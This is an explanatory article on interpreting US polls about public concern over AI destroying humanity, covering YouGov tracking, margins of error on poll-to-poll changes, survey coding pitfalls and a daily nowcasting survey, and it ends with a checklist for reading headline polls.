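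Roser restates Quinnipiac's 73% as the share who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is much closer, since it would be odd to worry about something one thought impossible. But the figure may understate how many people believe this, because some of the 25% who weren't concerned probably see a risk too small to worry about.

The Politico figure also depends on which answers are counted. Counting only "almost certain" gives 17%, adding "significant" gives 37%, and adding "moderate" gives 63%. Both The Express Tribune and Landymore rounded the last figure up to "about two-thirds", an increase larger than the poll's margin of error. An accurate summary would be "63% of US adults said there was at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who called it almost certain."

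### YouGov's repeated question

YouGov's question about AI and the end of the human race is the closest thing the United States has to a tracking poll on the subject.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first figure comes from a YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, and the second from a YouGov poll of 1,989. The third comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reports a survey of 1,110 adults, apparently also by YouGov. The last two come from YouGov (2025).

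What comes before the question seems to have little effect on the answers. In the first poll, people had just read about a proposed pause in AI research and the "profound risks to society and humanity" cited as the reason for it. Critics objected, so in the follow-up poll YouGov mentioned the pause later and asked first about extinction in general. The result was again 46%.

To test whether a change between two polls is more than luck, an analyst needs the margin of error on the *difference*, which is larger than the margin on either poll. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the sample sizes, it is

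1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

When two polls have the same margin of error, the margin on the difference between them is about 1.4 times as large. YouGov gave a margin of roughly 4 points for June 2025. If March's was the same, the margin on the difference was about 5.7 points, so the 6-point rise only just exceeds it.

Between March and June, the share of people very concerned about growing dependence on technology also rose, from 45% to 50%, and the shares very concerned about deepfakes, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by 5 points. These four increases are not independent evidence of rising concern, because the same people answered all the questions in each survey. If the June sample happened to include more people prone to worry, every figure would have gone up.

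In September 2026, YouGov reported that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. Even if YouGov had interviewed only 300 liberals each time, the margin of error on the 19-point rise would be about 8 points before weighting, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The conservative result is less conclusive, because with 300 conservatives in each poll, a 1-point fall would be compatible with anything from a 9-point fall to a 7-point rise.

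Comparing only the two dates also misses what happened in between. Concern among all adults fell by 10 points from April 2023 to late 2024, then regained most of that by June 2025. A campaigner could start the series in 2024 to show alarm growing, or compare April 2023 with June 2025 to show that nothing had changed.

Liberals' answers may have changed because they trust a new technology less when their opponents are in government. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two polls, and Donald Trump has dismissed warnings of extinction. The group of people who call themselves liberal may also have changed. YouGov's figures can't separate these explanations, or rule out that liberals found the warnings more convincing.

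### Unprompted mentions, from 7% to 24%

The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts those who name AI. It recruits people through Prolific and reports a sample size of 300, apparently for each of its four surveys, or *waves*.

| Wave | Named AI | Change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
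| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points | 0 to 10 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points | −2 to 8 |
| Latest | 24% | +9 points | 3 to 15 |

For the last step, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/300 + 0.24 × 0.76/300) ≈ 0.063

or 6.3 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. The middle step could easily be luck, and the first only just passes the test. The rise over the whole series is much more secure, at 17 points with an interval of about 11 to 23.

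The interval covers only random sampling error. The organisation's researchers call the method rough and don't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. They report that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that some answers contradict each other. They are more confident in the trend, partly because the estimates of extinction probability they also collected usually moved in a similar way.

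That confidence is reasonable as long as the errors stay the same from wave to wave. If Prolific's members always mention AI 5 points more often than the public does, the poll overstates the level but still measures the rise correctly. If that gap grows, the poll overstates the rise too. Respondents who get their answers from a chatbot could inflate the later figures, because ChatGPT was only a few weeks old in December 2022.

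Sorting the answers can also create a false trend. In the April 2024 wave, 15% was about 45 people, and in the latest wave, 24% was about 72. Suppose 10 of those 72 gave an ambiguous answer, such as "machines", that a stricter coder would not have counted. The latest figure would fall to 20.7%, and the rise would be 5.7 points, which is within the 6.1-point margin of error and could be due to chance. Researchers can guard against this by mixing the answers from all the waves, hiding the dates and having one person sort them all again.

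Because people can name only three causes, a rise in the share naming AI could mean they have become more afraid of AI or less afraid of, say, pandemics. When readers questioned this limit, one of the researchers replied that few people have three other serious worries about extinction. Publishing the trend for every cause would show whether AI had displaced another cause.

### The September 2026 polls and the news

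The autumn polls came amid public warnings about AI. Landymore's article of 18 September reports that an Anthropic researcher had resigned the week before, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called on the leading US companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Public First began interviewing on 13 September, during these events. Quinnipiac's release mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* refers to a series of warnings that same week.

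A brief scare and a lasting change of opinion look the same at first, as in these invented figures:

| Share concerned | August | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief scare | 50% | 60% | 51% |
| Lasting change | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Only the December poll can distinguish them, and it has to be large enough. With 1,000 people in each poll and a design effect of 1.8, the margin of error on the change from September to December would be just under 6 points, small enough to detect a 9-point fall. With 300 people in each, it would be more than 10 points, and the pollster could miss the fall.

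Pollsters who ran no survey in August can't detect even the September rise. Quinnipiac does have earlier data on one question, whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. In March, it found that views of AI were worsening, with 55% expecting more harm. In September the figure was 53%. If the two samples were about the same size (1,397 in March), the margin of error on that change is nearly 4 points before accounting for weighting, so a large rise in pessimism about daily life is unlikely. People may have become more worried about humanity's survival without expecting more harm from AI in their daily lives.

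Other evidence is mixed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious in a poll of 18–21 September. But questions like Quinnipiac's had produced figures of about 75% long before the September news. The 73% might therefore have been much the same in August, which makes it poor evidence of a surge.

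It isn't yet known whether any alarm in September has lasted, because later polls asked about other things. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on an AP-NORC poll in which 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. An Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, which Roser cites, found that 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". On 5 November, YouGov asked a broad question again in *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026). By early December, no pollster appears to have repeated a September question about human survival.

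### Surveying eleven people a day

One remedy is to ask a few people every day instead of many people once a year. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes an automated system that does this. Each day, it invites 11 Americans chosen at random from about 90,000 eligible Prolific members, pays them for a two-minute survey, publishes the anonymised answers and updates a public web page. Jones calls this *nowcasting*, a term from meteorology for estimating the present and the very near future.

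Respondents say how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", on a seven-point scale that Jones converts to −3 to +3. From 18 April 2024 to 31 May 2026, the system collected answers from 8,551 people on 766 days. Each person received $0.30, and Prolific charged a third on top, so the whole series cost about

8,551 × $0.30 × 1.33 ≈ $3,400

Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 daily estimates to 0.46 in the last 30. Jones gives margins of about 0.05 for these averages, which look too small for roughly 330 people. His comparison of people who trust others with people who are wary of them implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6. The margin should then be

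1.96 × 1.6 / √330 ≈ 0.17

and the margin on the difference about 0.24. The fall of 0.53 is more than twice that, so it still looks real.

The daily data also show when opinion turned. Jones fitted two straight lines to the series and estimated from the data where they met. Support rose by about 0.41 points a year until around 18 April 2025, then fell by about 0.98 points a year. The date has a standard error of 19 days, so the turn probably came between mid-March and late May. A researcher who surveyed people only in April 2024 and May 2026 would have seen a small decline and missed the rise.

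YouGov's series partly matches Jones's, since concern about extinction was near its lowest in March 2025 and had risen by June. But the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively had already risen from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, when Jones's respondents were still becoming more supportive. The two series use different questions and samples, so they wouldn't necessarily change direction in the same month.

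Jones also found that Republicans had been more supportive of AI development than Democrats since December 2024, just after the Republican Party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. He suggests that support for powerful technologies may depend on which party is in power. This is still a hypothesis, though it fits YouGov's finding about liberals.

Eleven people a day are too few to measure the effect of one day's news, because the margin of error on a daily average is close to a full point on the scale. Comparing the month before an event with the month after could detect a shift of about a quarter of a point or more. Surveying 100 people a day would cost about $40 and allow the same comparison to detect shifts of less than a tenth of a point. A larger sample of Prolific's members wouldn't be representative of the country, however, and the sample Jones describes has few people over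 65.

His question isn't about extinction, but the code is public, so anyone can copy the system. For extinction estimates, the share of people who answer 10% or more would be a better measure to track than the median, which can stay at 5% for months. A series started by summer 2026 would have included readings from before, during and after the September warnings.

### A checklist for reading a headline poll

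1. Find the exact question and compare its verb with the headline's. If people said they were "concerned", the headline shouldn't say that they "expect" or "fear" anything.
2. See which answers the reporter added together, then leave out the mildest one and recalculate.
3. Check whether the event was extinction, "destroying humanity", a threat or some lesser harm, and whether the question set a time limit.
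4. Find out who answered and how the pollster recruited them. Voters aren't the same as adults, and an opt-in panel isn't a random sample.
5. Look up the interview dates and what was in the news that week.
6. If the headline claims a change, make sure that the wording, answers and sampling method stayed the same. Multiply the margin of error by 1.4 and see whether the change is larger.
7. Look for readings between the two dates, and be suspicious if the comparison starts at an unusually high or low point.
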